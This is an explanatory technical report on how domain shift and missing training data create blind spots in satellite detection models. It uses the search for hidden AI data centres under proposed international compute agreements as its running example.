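# Domain shift and training-data blind spots in intelligence detection models

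## Detection models and how they are used to monitor agreements

A detection model, or detector, is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to mark where a given kind of object or site appears in an image. Governments, companies and researchers run detectors on satellite and aerial images to look for ships, farms, solar panels or military equipment, usually because they have far more images than their staff can examine. Arms control is a natural use because a state that has signed an agreement may keep an undeclared site, and a monitor (another state, or an international body that checks compliance) would want to find it in these images.

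Detectors work best on images that resemble the ones they learned from. The domain of a set of images is the conditions behind it: the place, the design of the sites, the sensor and the season. A domain shift is a difference between the training domain and the domain where the model is used. A detector has a blind spot if it systematically misses some kind of real target, which can happen when the training data held few or no examples of that kind. If the detector misses a site, nobody may look there, and the monitor may wrongly conclude that the state is complying.

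### From image to alarm

A satellite image from the company Maxar usually covers an area 16 kilometres on a side, according to Vandy Tombs, a mathematician interviewed for Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear safeguards, security in information age requires integrated approach*. If each pixel is half a metre across, the image is 32,000 pixels wide, too large for most models to process at once, so software first cuts it into tiles. Tiles 512 pixels wide, or 256 metres on the ground, give about 4,000 per image. In practice there are more, because tiles usually overlap so that a building on a border appears whole in at least one of them. Larger areas require many more tiles. To look for brick kilns in five regions of South and Central Asia, Nazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale*, assembled more than 1.3 million tiles with pixels 15 centimetres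 across.

The model then gives each tile, or each box it draws inside a tile, a score, typically between 0 and 1. A high score means that the pixels resemble the labelled examples of the target, but the score is not necessarily a reliable probability that the target is there. Some models also trace the target's outline pixel by pixel, which is called segmentation. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used segmentation to map solar farms and wind turbines around the world. Whatever the form of the output, the operator chooses a threshold. Scores above it become alarms, and the rest go unreported.

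A person normally reviews a detection model's alarms. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and targeting, shows possible targets inside a yellow box on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for confirming the label, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Civilian projects work the same way. Development Seed, a mapping company working for UNICEF, ran a classifier over tiles from five African countries, and expert mappers then confirmed about 18,000 schools missing from earlier maps.

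### Counting the errors

To measure how well a detector works, its builders need ground truth, which is independent knowledge of what is at each place. In the invented example below, a country is divided into 100,000 tiles, 50 of which hold a real site.

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real sites flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Real sites missed (false negatives) | 5 | 20 |
| Alarms with no site (false positives) | 405 | 10 |
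| Recall: share of real sites found | 45 of 50 = 90% | 30 of 50 = 60% |
| Precision: share of alarms that are real | 45 of 450 = 10% | 30 of 40 = 75% |

The two columns describe the same model at different thresholds. Lowering the threshold raises recall, and so reduces the miss rate (one minus recall), but gives analysts more alarms to check. Which setting is better depends on the consequences of each error. For a monitor, a false positive takes up some minutes of an analyst's time or, if it gets further than that, leads to an awkward request for an inspection, whereas a false negative can defeat the purpose of the agreement. This favors a low threshold, as long as the staff can keep up with the alarms.

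Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that never raised an alarm would still classify about 99.95% of the tiles in this example correctly. Precision also depends heavily on how rare the target is. If the country had 5 sites instead of 50, the detector at the lower threshold would still raise about 405 false alarms but find only four or five real sites.

Real detectors can do much better than the invented one. Faunalytics' *Using Satellite Imagery To Spot Industrial Animal Farms* reports a precision of 91% and a recall of 89% for a model that searches for large livestock farms. Those figures apply to the four countries that supplied its training data, and calculating them required a list of known farms. Nobody outside a state can compile such a list of its hidden facilities, so a monitor has to estimate recall from known sites and hope that the hidden ones look similar.

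### Sensors and resolution

Most of the imagery that analysts buy is electro-optical, which means satellites record reflected sunlight and produce images that look much like photographs from above. This requires daylight and a clear sky, but clouds cover more than half of the globe at any given time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has built tools that mark cloud pixel by pixel so that analysts can keep the clear parts of images they would otherwise throw away.

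Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites send out their own radio pulses and build images from the echoes, so they can work at night and through cloud. These images show how surfaces and edges return radio waves. A model trained only on photographs has learned little that applies to them, so developers train separate models for radar. Spanier, Hoeser and Kuenzer (2025), in *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, trained models on images from a European radar mission and tested what artificial training examples add.

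Thermal infrared imagery records emitted heat. SatVu, a company that sells this imagery, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that customers can use it to tell which substations and cooling units at a site are under load. This is a vendor's claim, but the physics behind it is simple, since computers turn the electricity they use into heat.

Resolution is the length of ground that one pixel covers. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, counts anything finer than one metre as high resolution. In its study of a construction site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, free images from October 2024 with ten-metre pixels showed the outline of the plot and a dark line across it. Sharper images a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road. An analyst needs pixels of 50 centimetres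 or less to pick out substations, generators and cooling equipment. Thermal images are still much coarser. SatVu's newest satellite, in orbit since March 2026, reaches 3.5 metres at best.

Fine-resolution commercial imagery costs roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation's report. Even at the lowest price, one pass over a country of 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of South Korea, would cost $1.5 million, and a monitor would want to repeat it.

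### What a monitor does with a detector

The most ambitious use is broad search, in which a model scans a whole region for undeclared sites. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the armed forces and policymakers, plans to improve and scale up its "Broad Area Search", according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. One NGA programme both monitors known locations and searches for unknown behaviour at unknown locations.

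Checking a declared site is easier, because the monitor knows where to look and has a statement to compare with the picture. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, routinely uses satellite imagery to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Aerial photographs allowed a similar check in a local dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre. Photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35, and after public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones. People counted those turbines, but a detector could take over this sort of work.

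In both kinds of work, detectors usually serve to cue analysts, who may then direct inspectors or order a closer image. Analysts need cueing because there are too many images to review by hand. In 2022, Maxar's technology chief told CSIS that one day of the company's satellite images would keep one person busy for an estimated 85 years. Analysts therefore mostly see what the software flags. They can quickly discard a false positive, but they can't correct a false negative because they never see the tile.

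NGA is the largest known user of detection models. Since January 2023 it has run the imagery side of Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme. It has also planned more than $700 million of contracts for labelling images and announced a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models for robustness and reliability. The use of these models in nuclear inspection is less advanced. Scott Stewart, a data scientist at Oak Ridge, described the IAEA as "especially interested" in machine learning, since thousands of facilities yield more imagery than its staff can look through. That interest does not mean the IAEA relies on machine learning, and Stewart's colleagues identify the scarcity of labelled examples in nuclear nonproliferation as an obstacle.

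### Limits on AI and the search for data centres

Governments have agreed on very little that a satellite could check. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official texts add a communication channel for AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in November, the US treasury secretary announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these measures caps the computing power that a country may own or use, so they don't require anyone to look for data centres. A cap also seemed distant, since Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi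 AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the dispute over AI chips was unresolved.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Four of them would cap the computation used to train a model, at levels between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. It would also forbid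 anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

A cap of this kind fails if a state keeps chips where inspectors never go. The draft treaty therefore obliges its members to locate existing chips, and *The Closing Window* (2026) would bring every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat finding hidden AI data centres as a separate goal of verification. Other states must check the computing that a state declares and also satisfy themselves that it has no undeclared sites. Even a rule that covers only how companies train their models, and does not limit data centres, therefore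 requires a search for hidden ones.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite surveillance, always alongside other methods such as power monitoring, inspections or whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images as a less robust supplement to chip security features, monitoring devices, interviews and intelligence work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites most useful as a first filter for facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) or more. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller. Even a facility with 100 chips fits in a shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside, so no overhead detector could enforce the 16-chip limit directly.

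In its 2026 report, the Federation of American Scientists called the practical use of automated data-centre detection "primarily conceptual", because a model would need large quantities of training imagery and data centres are hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings. That description is a little too strong, since Joshua Clymer had already published a data-centre classifier in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This shows that a program can recognise large data centres, but it is a single piece of open research, and a national search would depend just as much on how many warehouses and factories such a program flags by mistake.

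Most work published since the Federation's report has taken other approaches. The satellite company Vantor (2026) offers object-detection models that track construction at sites the customer already knows. The research group Epoch AI finds sites through news, rumours and existing databases, then examines them in satellite images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group's warning that some sites will be too obscure to find this way. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) used some 15,000 web pages to compile a much larger inventory of 9,946 data centres of all kinds. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a detector that searches a whole country's imagery for data centres, with measured recall and precision. Intelligence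 agencies may have one, but everyone else has to rely mainly on detectors of other things for evidence of how such a detector would fail.

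## Kinds of domain shift and the meaning of a blind spot

Findings about detectors of ships or farms apply to data-centre detectors only if they fail for similar reasons. It therefore helps to sort domain shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Some shifts do not affect recall, while others require training examples that a monitor may be unable to get.

Let x be an image tile and y its label, which is 1 if the tile holds a real site and 0 if it doesn't. The training examples come from a source domain with probability distribution p_S, and the monitor uses the model in a target domain with distribution p_T. ("Target domain" means the place of use, not the thing the monitor is looking for.) In either domain, there are two equivalent ways to write the probability that an image and a label occur together:

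p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common an image is, and p(y|x) is the chance that a given image shows a site. In the other version, p(y) is how common sites are, and p(x|y) describes what places with or without a site look like. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies the main types of shift by which of these terms change. Different authors use different names for the types, and Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, blame this for much of the confusion among newcomers.

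### Changes in images, labels and meaning

Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but the probability of each label for a given image stays the same: p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x). For example, if a detector trained on images of temperate farmland is run over a desert, sand and bare rock fill most tiles, but a tile with long halls, a substation and rows of cooling units is as likely as before to show a data centre. Covariate shift is hard to avoid in satellite work because people choose training points by interpreting photographs or visiting places, and neither method samples the world evenly. *Recent Advances in Domain Adaptation for the Classification of Remote Sensing Data* (2021) treats it as one of the milder problems. The relationship the model learned between images and labels still holds, though the model may have learned too little about the kinds of images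 it now encounters.

Under label shift, sites become rarer or more common but look the same, so p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y) while p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y). Developers often cause this by training on roughly as many sites as empty tiles. Recall doesn't change, since it depends only on how real sites look, but precision can fall sharply. The invented detector of the previous section had a precision of 10% at its lower threshold. On a test set of 1,000 sites and 1,000 empty tiles, it would raise about 900 correct alarms and four false ones, a precision of 99.6%.

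The scores need correcting too. Lemberger and Panico derive a rule that multiplies the score for each label by p_T(y)/p_S(y), then rescales the results to add up to one. If half of the training tiles held sites but only 1 in 2,000 does in the target domain, a score of 0.9 becomes about 0.0045. The rule requires an estimate of how common sites are in the target domain, which an iterative procedure can produce from unlabelled data. In one medical test they describe, the procedure estimated the share of one class at 24.8% when the truth was 20%, which was close enough to raise accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. An estimate that far off would be useless to a monitor, because the error of 4.8 percentage points is nearly a hundred times the share of tiles that hold a site.

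In concept shift, the same input has different label probabilities in the source and target domains (p_S(y|x) ≠ p_T(y|x)). A long hall with cooling units and a substation might nearly always be a data centre in one country and a refrigerated warehouse in another. A common cause is a variable missing from the data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrated this by deliberately omitting education from census records. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was right for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. When they added education to the West Virginia records and retrained the model, it reached 70% in Maryland without any training examples from that state. For a monitor, data on heat or electricity use might similarly help distinguish two kinds of building that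 look alike from above.

Real shifts usually combine several of these changes, and it can be impossible to tell which one has happened. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. A well-calibrated score stays calibrated under covariate shift, so the tile that scored 0.9 above has a 90% chance of holding a site, but under label shift the chance is less than half a percent. A monitor with unlabelled images of a closed country has to assume one kind of shift or obtain some ground truth.

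### A different mix of designs

Real sites come in several designs, and a detector is rarely equally good at all of them. In a subpopulation shift, each design looks the same as before but the proportions change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write the two domains as mixtures of the same groups with different weights:

p_S(x, y) = Σ α_g p_g(x, y)

p_T(x, y) = Σ β_g p_g(x, y)

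Here g indexes the groups, and the shares α_g and β_g each sum to one. A hypothetical data-centre detector might have a recall of 0.95 on sites with open substations and 0.40 on sites with enclosed ones.

| | Open | Enclosed | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source country | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895 |
| Target country | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51 |

The model is the same in both rows, but it misses about one site in ten in the source country and about half in the target country. Recall falls by 5.5 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of enclosed sites, so it drops below 0.80 once that share passes about 27%. A monitor that tested the detector only in the source country would report a recall of 0.895 and have no reason to doubt it.

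*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, typically evaluates models under subpopulation shift by their performance on the worst group. In the example that figure is 0.40, and it doesn't depend on the mix of groups. A monitor that doesn't know how many foreign data centres have enclosed substations can therefore still use it as a lower bound, provided that the monitor's list of designs is complete.

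The gap between designs arises partly because standard training minimises the average error. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, explain that a model may learn too little about the features that identify a rare group, or come to rely on incidental features of a common one. They add that a change of location often changes the mix of groups too. The same kind of object can also look different in a new location, as Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *OT on the Map* with overhead views of houses in the United States and Egypt. Groups can also be defined by scene. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, found that the vehicle detectors they examined were repeatedly weak in urban and industrial scenes.

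### Reweighting and where it breaks down

If a developer knows how the proportions have changed, there is a way to correct for it. The quantity of interest is the target risk R_T, the model's average loss in the target domain, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. By definition:

R_T = Σ p_T(x, y) · loss(x, y)

Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x, y) changes nothing but turns this into an average over the source domain:

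R_T = Σ p_S(x, y) · [p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y)] · loss(x, y)

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same above and below the line in the brackets, so it cancels:

R_T = Σ p_S(x, y) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · loss(x, y)

The target risk therefore equals the source risk with each example weighted by p_T(x)/p_S(x), a method called importance weighting. In the substation example, we count only real sites and set the loss to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. An open site in the source data gets a weight of 20/90, or about 0.22, and an enclosed one gets 80/10, or 8. The weighted miss rate is 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 8 × 0.60 = 0.49, so recall is 0.51, as in the table. For this calculation, the developer needed the target country's mix of open and enclosed sites but no labelled sites from that country.

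Training can use the same weights, so that errors on enclosed sites count more. Cai and colleagues tried this with an employment model whose training data over-represented people aged 25 or younger. Its accuracy on the general population rose from 69% to 80%.

Large weights, however, make the result depend on very few examples. If the source data hold 100 sites and the ten enclosed ones carry 80% of the total weight, the standard formula gives an effective sample size of about 16 sites. If only one site is enclosed and it carries the same 80%, the effective sample size is fewer than two. *Mandoline* (2021) describes the same loss of effective sample size when two domains barely overlap. Reweighting also may not change what a model learns. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that a maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap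 between two classes, is the same whatever weights the examples have.

The method breaks down completely where p_S(x) is zero and p_T(x) is not. The ratio then has zero in its denominator, and there is no training example to attach a weight to. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, define the support of a distribution as the set of all (x, y) with a probability above zero. Support is missing when the target domain includes something outside the support of the source domain:

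p_S(x, y) = 0 but p_T(x, y) > 0

Suppose the source data contain no enclosed substations. Each open site gets a weight of 20/100, or 0.2, and the weighted miss rate is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The true miss rate is 0.01 + 0.8m, where m is the unknown miss rate on enclosed sites, so it could range from 0.01 to 0.81. Analysts commonly rescale the weights to average one, which would raise the estimate to 0.05. The monitor would then show a recall of 0.95 in a country where the true recall might be as low as 0.19.

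Fang and colleagues proved that when support is missing, the basic weighted risk is always lower than the true risk if every prediction has at least a small positive loss. Underestimating risk is dangerous for a monitor because it makes a detector look better than it is. Cai and colleagues also tested this case by training their employment model only on people aged 25 or younger. The model was right for 66% of the general population. They then collected data on older people, which raised the figure to 73%.

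### What counts as a blind spot

This failure supplies a strict definition. A design d is a blind spot of a detector if it meets all of these conditions:

- The training data contain no real sites of this design: p_S(d|y=1) = 0.
- Such sites exist in the target domain: p_T(d|y=1) > 0.
- The detector systematically misses them.

Enclosed substations in the 90/10 example are therefore a weakness, not a blind spot in this strict sense. The developer has labelled examples of them, can measure the recall of 0.40, and can give them more weight. In ordinary use, the term also covers designs with only a handful of training examples, which is reasonable because a recall estimate based on two or three sites is very unreliable. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) applies the term to any coherent set of images on which a model does significantly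 worse, whatever the cause.

The strict sense is useful because the usual tests do not detect this kind of blind spot. Developers normally test on a held-out part of their labelled data, so if the full collection has no enclosed substations, the test set has none either. The model's scores may not reveal the problem either. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) describes a classifier that could separate the dogs from the cats in its training images by colour alone. It labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Similarly, a detector could give an unfamiliar data centre a score close to zero, and the tile would look no more suspicious than one showing an ordinary warehouse.

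### Shortcut learning

A model can also miss a familiar building because it never learned to recognise the building itself. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, and its accuracy fell to chance on test images where position no longer indicated the shape. They also cite a model for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token in the picture, and did surprisingly badly at hospitals outside its training data.

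A military example is MSTAR, a collection of radar images of vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Researchers have used it ever since to test target recognition. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes experiments that separated the vehicles from their backgrounds. A network that saw only the background still identified the right vehicle more than 40% of the time. Removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while hiding the vehicle cut it to 27%. According to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), the benchmark normally conceals this dependence on the background because its backgrounds are correlated with the vehicles. These results come from one old, small dataset, but it was a standard test, and high scores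 on it were weaker evidence of vehicle recognition than they appeared to be.

A shortcut doesn't have to be irrelevant to the target. Data centres do need a lot of power, so a substation is a sensible clue. Suppose that half of the large flat-roofed halls in a training set are data centres and half are warehouses, and that open substations stand beside 90% of the data centres and 10% of the warehouses. Yang and colleagues express the effect of such a clue as a factor:

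p(a|y, core) / p(a|core)

Here a is the clue and "core" is the set of features that define the class. Half of the halls have an open substation, so the factor for a data centre is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 with an open substation and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 without one. A model that can't otherwise tell the halls apart starts from 0.5, so its score becomes 0.9 with an open substation and 0.1 without one.

In the target country, only 20% of data centres have open substations, and everything else is the same. A hall without one is a data centre with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.45), or about 0.47. The model still gives it 0.1, far below even a lenient threshold of 0.3. It would also keep flagging warehouses beside substations. More images from the source country wouldn't help, because substations are a useful clue there.

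### Failures with other causes

Low recall in a new country does not by itself show that a domain shift is responsible, because overfitting can also cause it. An overfitted model has memorised peculiarities of individual training images and does badly on new ones, even from the same place. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the model on images they set aside from the source domain. That test does not detect a shortcut, and it can also miss a strict blind spot.

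The new country may also simply be harder. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with software that counts heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are hard to separate for any model, wherever its training images came from. The fair comparison is between two models on the same target images, one from the source domain (M_S) and one from the target domain (M_T). Zhang and colleagues turn this into a percentage:

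transfer penalty = [accuracy of M_S − accuracy of M_T] / accuracy of M_T

The same formula works for recall, which fell from 0.895 to 0.51 in the substation example. If a model trained in the target country reached 0.85 there, the penalty would be −40% and the shift would explain most of the fall. If the local model reached only 0.60, the penalty would be −15% and most of the fall would come from sites that are hard to see. The comparison requires many labelled sites in the target country, so a monitor can make it for ordinary data centres in a friendly state but not for hidden ones in a closed state.

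Poor image quality is a separate problem from domain shift when it removes the evidence. If cloud covers a site, or each pixel is larger than the equipment that identifies the site, no training data will make the detector find it. A rough check is whether an experienced analyst can find the site in the same tile, which would show that the evidence is still there. When the evidence remains, poor image quality can still cause a domain shift. For example, a model trained only on clear images may fail on haze that a person sees through easily.

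Undue trust is an error analysts make after the model has produced its output. It happens when the software labels a cold store as a data centre and the analyst confirms the label without checking it properly, or when an analyst takes the absence of alarms as proof that there is nothing to find. Domain shift makes this habit more harmful because the detector's good record comes from a different domain. But the habit would be a problem even without domain shift, and retraining the model would not fix it.

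### Hard cases

The first case is a familiar data-centre design under snow, which the detector has seen only in summer images. Snow changes how the site looks but not whether it is a data centre, so this is a covariate shift. Whether support is missing depends on how the case is described, because the training data include the design but not the design in winter. No two satellite images match pixel for pixel, so nearly every new image is strictly outside the support, and the idea is useful only for kinds of images that people have chosen to distinguish. If the detector systematically misses snow-covered sites, it has a blind spot for the season rather than the design. This is easier for a monitor to fix, because winter images of any known site of that design would help, and nobody has to guess what a secret facility looks like. If the snow hides the equipment altogether, the problem is image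 quality.

A detector may also find a design that was absent from its training data. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in four squares. The training data cover only the two squares on the left, with red points above and blue points below. In one version, the squares on the right follow the same pattern, and a model that extends its boundary in a straight line classifies everything correctly. In the other, the colours on the right are reversed, and the same model's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. The training data are identical in both versions, so nobody can tell from them which version the model will be used on. By the strict definition, a new design that the detector finds anyway is a case of missing support but not a blind spot. Finding one such design is also weak evidence that the detector will find the next, which may differ in the feature the model relies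 on.

A warehouse converted to computing is the hardest case for a detector. If the conversion leaves the outside unchanged, the image stays the same but its correct label changes, which is concept shift. Suppose a country has 1,000 identical warehouses and five of them now hold chips. From the image alone, each has a 0.5% chance of being a data centre, so a detector can only flag all 1,000 or none. Because the problem lies in the imagery rather than the training set, labelled examples of converted warehouses would not help, and this is not a blind spot in the strict sense. A monitor would need another kind of evidence, as Cai and colleagues needed education records. Most large conversions would probably require extra cooling and power equipment, though. If some of it stands outdoors and the owner does not hide it, the building becomes a new design that a detector could learn.

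## Detectors moved from one country to another

Researchers who study ordinary buildings have labelled images from many countries, so they can compare a model trained locally with one trained abroad on the same test images, which a monitor usually can't do. The foreign model's performance loss ranges from almost none to more than 90%, and the distance between the two places is a poor predictor of its size.

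FMoW-WILDS, an early benchmark from the 2020 WILDS collection, tests how well models sort satellite images from more than 200 countries into 62 types of building and land use. Crasto and Rolf report that a model with standard training was right for 67.1% of the test images overall but 47.6% on its worst continent. Africa supplied 2% of the training images and 12% of the test images. The benchmark can't isolate the effect of geography because the training and test images differ in year as well as region, as *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) notes. The 19.5-point gap also doesn't show how well a model trained on the worst continent would have done there.

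### Floods, hurricanes and climate zones

*Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) tests six object detectors on three datasets. One dataset shows buildings after floods in India and the United States. The detector must draw a box around each building and label it damaged or undamaged.

The detectors' scores rely on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area a predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of one third. A prediction counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU reaches a set level. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold step by step gives a series of precision and recall values, and average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall. The final score, mean average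 precision (mAP), averages this over the classes and over ten IoU levels from 0.50 to 0.95, and has a maximum of 100.

The results below are for GLIP, a detector that builds on pretraining with images and text.

| mAP | Tested on India | Tested on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on India | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Trained on the United States | 3.3 | 30.7 |
| Loss from foreign training | 51% | 61% |

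The losses in the last row compare two models on the same test images, so they equal the previous section's transfer penalty with the sign reversed. The other five detectors had losses of 51% to 72% in India and 65% to 93% in the United States.

Comparing one model's scores across countries gives a very different impression from comparing models on the same images. The American model fell 27.4 points, from 30.7 at home to 3.3 in India. But a model trained in India reached only 6.7 there, so 24 of those points reflect how hard the Indian images are for any of these models. In the United States, the Indian model did 61% worse than the American model on the same images. Someone who saw only the Indian model's two scores might think it had transferred well, because it scored higher in the United States than at home.

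Part of that 61% may come from the amount of training data, since the Indian training set has about 20,000 labelled buildings and the American one about 31,000. In the supplement to *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (2025), GLIP trained on both countries at once scored 6.5 in India and 30.8 in the United States, almost the same as the models trained on each country alone.

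The strict IoU levels somewhat overstate the losses for a monitor, who needs to know which tile to examine and can tolerate a badly drawn box. At an IoU level of 0.50 alone, GLIP's loss was 46% in India and 52% in the United States. Even these figures don't directly measure the loss in recall, because mAP falls when a detector raises more false alarms as well as when it misses more buildings.

The same researchers divided a worldwide set of images with 30-centimetre pixels into tropical, arid and temperate zones. Training in a different zone lowered the detectors' scores by 36–49% in the tropical zone and 41–56% in the temperate one, but only 7–25% in the arid zone. Two of the six detectors scored higher on arid images when trained on temperate images than when trained on arid ones. Grounding DINO, the strongest detector overall, scored 11.4 with temperate training and 10.8 with arid training,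 probably because the temperate training set had almost three times as many labelled objects. A monitor with only a few examples from the target country may therefore get better results by training on a large foreign collection.

In the third dataset, the domains are four hurricanes that struck North America. GLIP's losses from training on a different hurricane ranged from 53% to 76%, compared with 51% and 61% in the flood experiment. The storms differed in appearance and also in the share of buildings damaged, which is a label shift. About 21% of the labelled buildings in the training set for Hurricane Florence had damage, compared with 82% for Hurricane Matthew. Training on the three other hurricanes together raised GLIP's score on Florence from an average of 19.0 to 30.7, against 40.8 for local training, although three storms also supply more training images than one.

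For a monitor, the kind of error a detector makes matters as much as the size of its drop in performance. When Al-Emadi and colleagues tested tropical-trained detectors on arid images, the largest source of error was misclassification, in which the detector drew a box in the right place but gave it the wrong label. In a search for data centres, a data centre labelled "warehouse" would raise no alarm and would count as a false negative.

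Like detectors, models that classify whole images have difficulty in new regions. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) introduces a large dataset for this kind of classification, with images from different parts of the world. Recent training methods designed to cope with new regions all performed about equally weakly. Standard training combined with CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, did better than these methods.

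### France, Texas and Christchurch

Moubane (2026), in *FOTBCD*, compared change-detection models trained on images from three places. These models compare two images of the same place from different years and mark the pixels where a building has appeared or disappeared. FOTBCD is a French dataset of about 28,000 image pairs from 28 departments, the country's administrative districts. Moubane reserved three departments for validation and testing. The two older datasets are much narrower. LEVIR-CD+ covers 20 areas in Texas, and WHU-CD consists of one very large pair of aerial images of Christchurch, New Zealand, taken before and after the 2011 earthquake.

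For this task, IoU compares the pixels that the model marks with the pixels that really changed.

| IoU | Tested on France | Tested on Texas | Tested on Christchurch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on France | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Trained on Texas | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Trained on Christchurch | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

If a model marks the right total area, an IoU of 0.82 means that it finds 90% of the changed pixels, and an IoU of 0.30 means that it finds 46%. The French model scored 0.82 in departments that had supplied no training images, so it worked well in new parts of France. The models from Texas and Christchurch did much worse on the same French images.

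Moubane attributes the pattern to geographic diversity, which is a reasonable explanation for France and Christchurch. The French model lost 22% of the local score in Christchurch, and the Christchurch model lost 58% in France. A national dataset probably includes suburbs that resemble Christchurch, but one city can't supply examples of everything from French farm villages to the dense blocks around Paris. In the terms of the previous section, most of Christchurch may lie within the support of the French training data, while much of France lies outside the support of the Christchurch data.

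The diversity of the training data doesn't explain the results for Texas. The French and Texan models did equally badly on each other's images, although the French model had trained on 25 departments and the Texan model on 20 small areas. The Christchurch model had the narrowest training set, yet it nearly matched the local model in Texas. Moubane describes large drops between Texas and Christchurch, but the table shows only one, for the Texan model, which scored 0.54 in Christchurch, where the local model scored 0.89.

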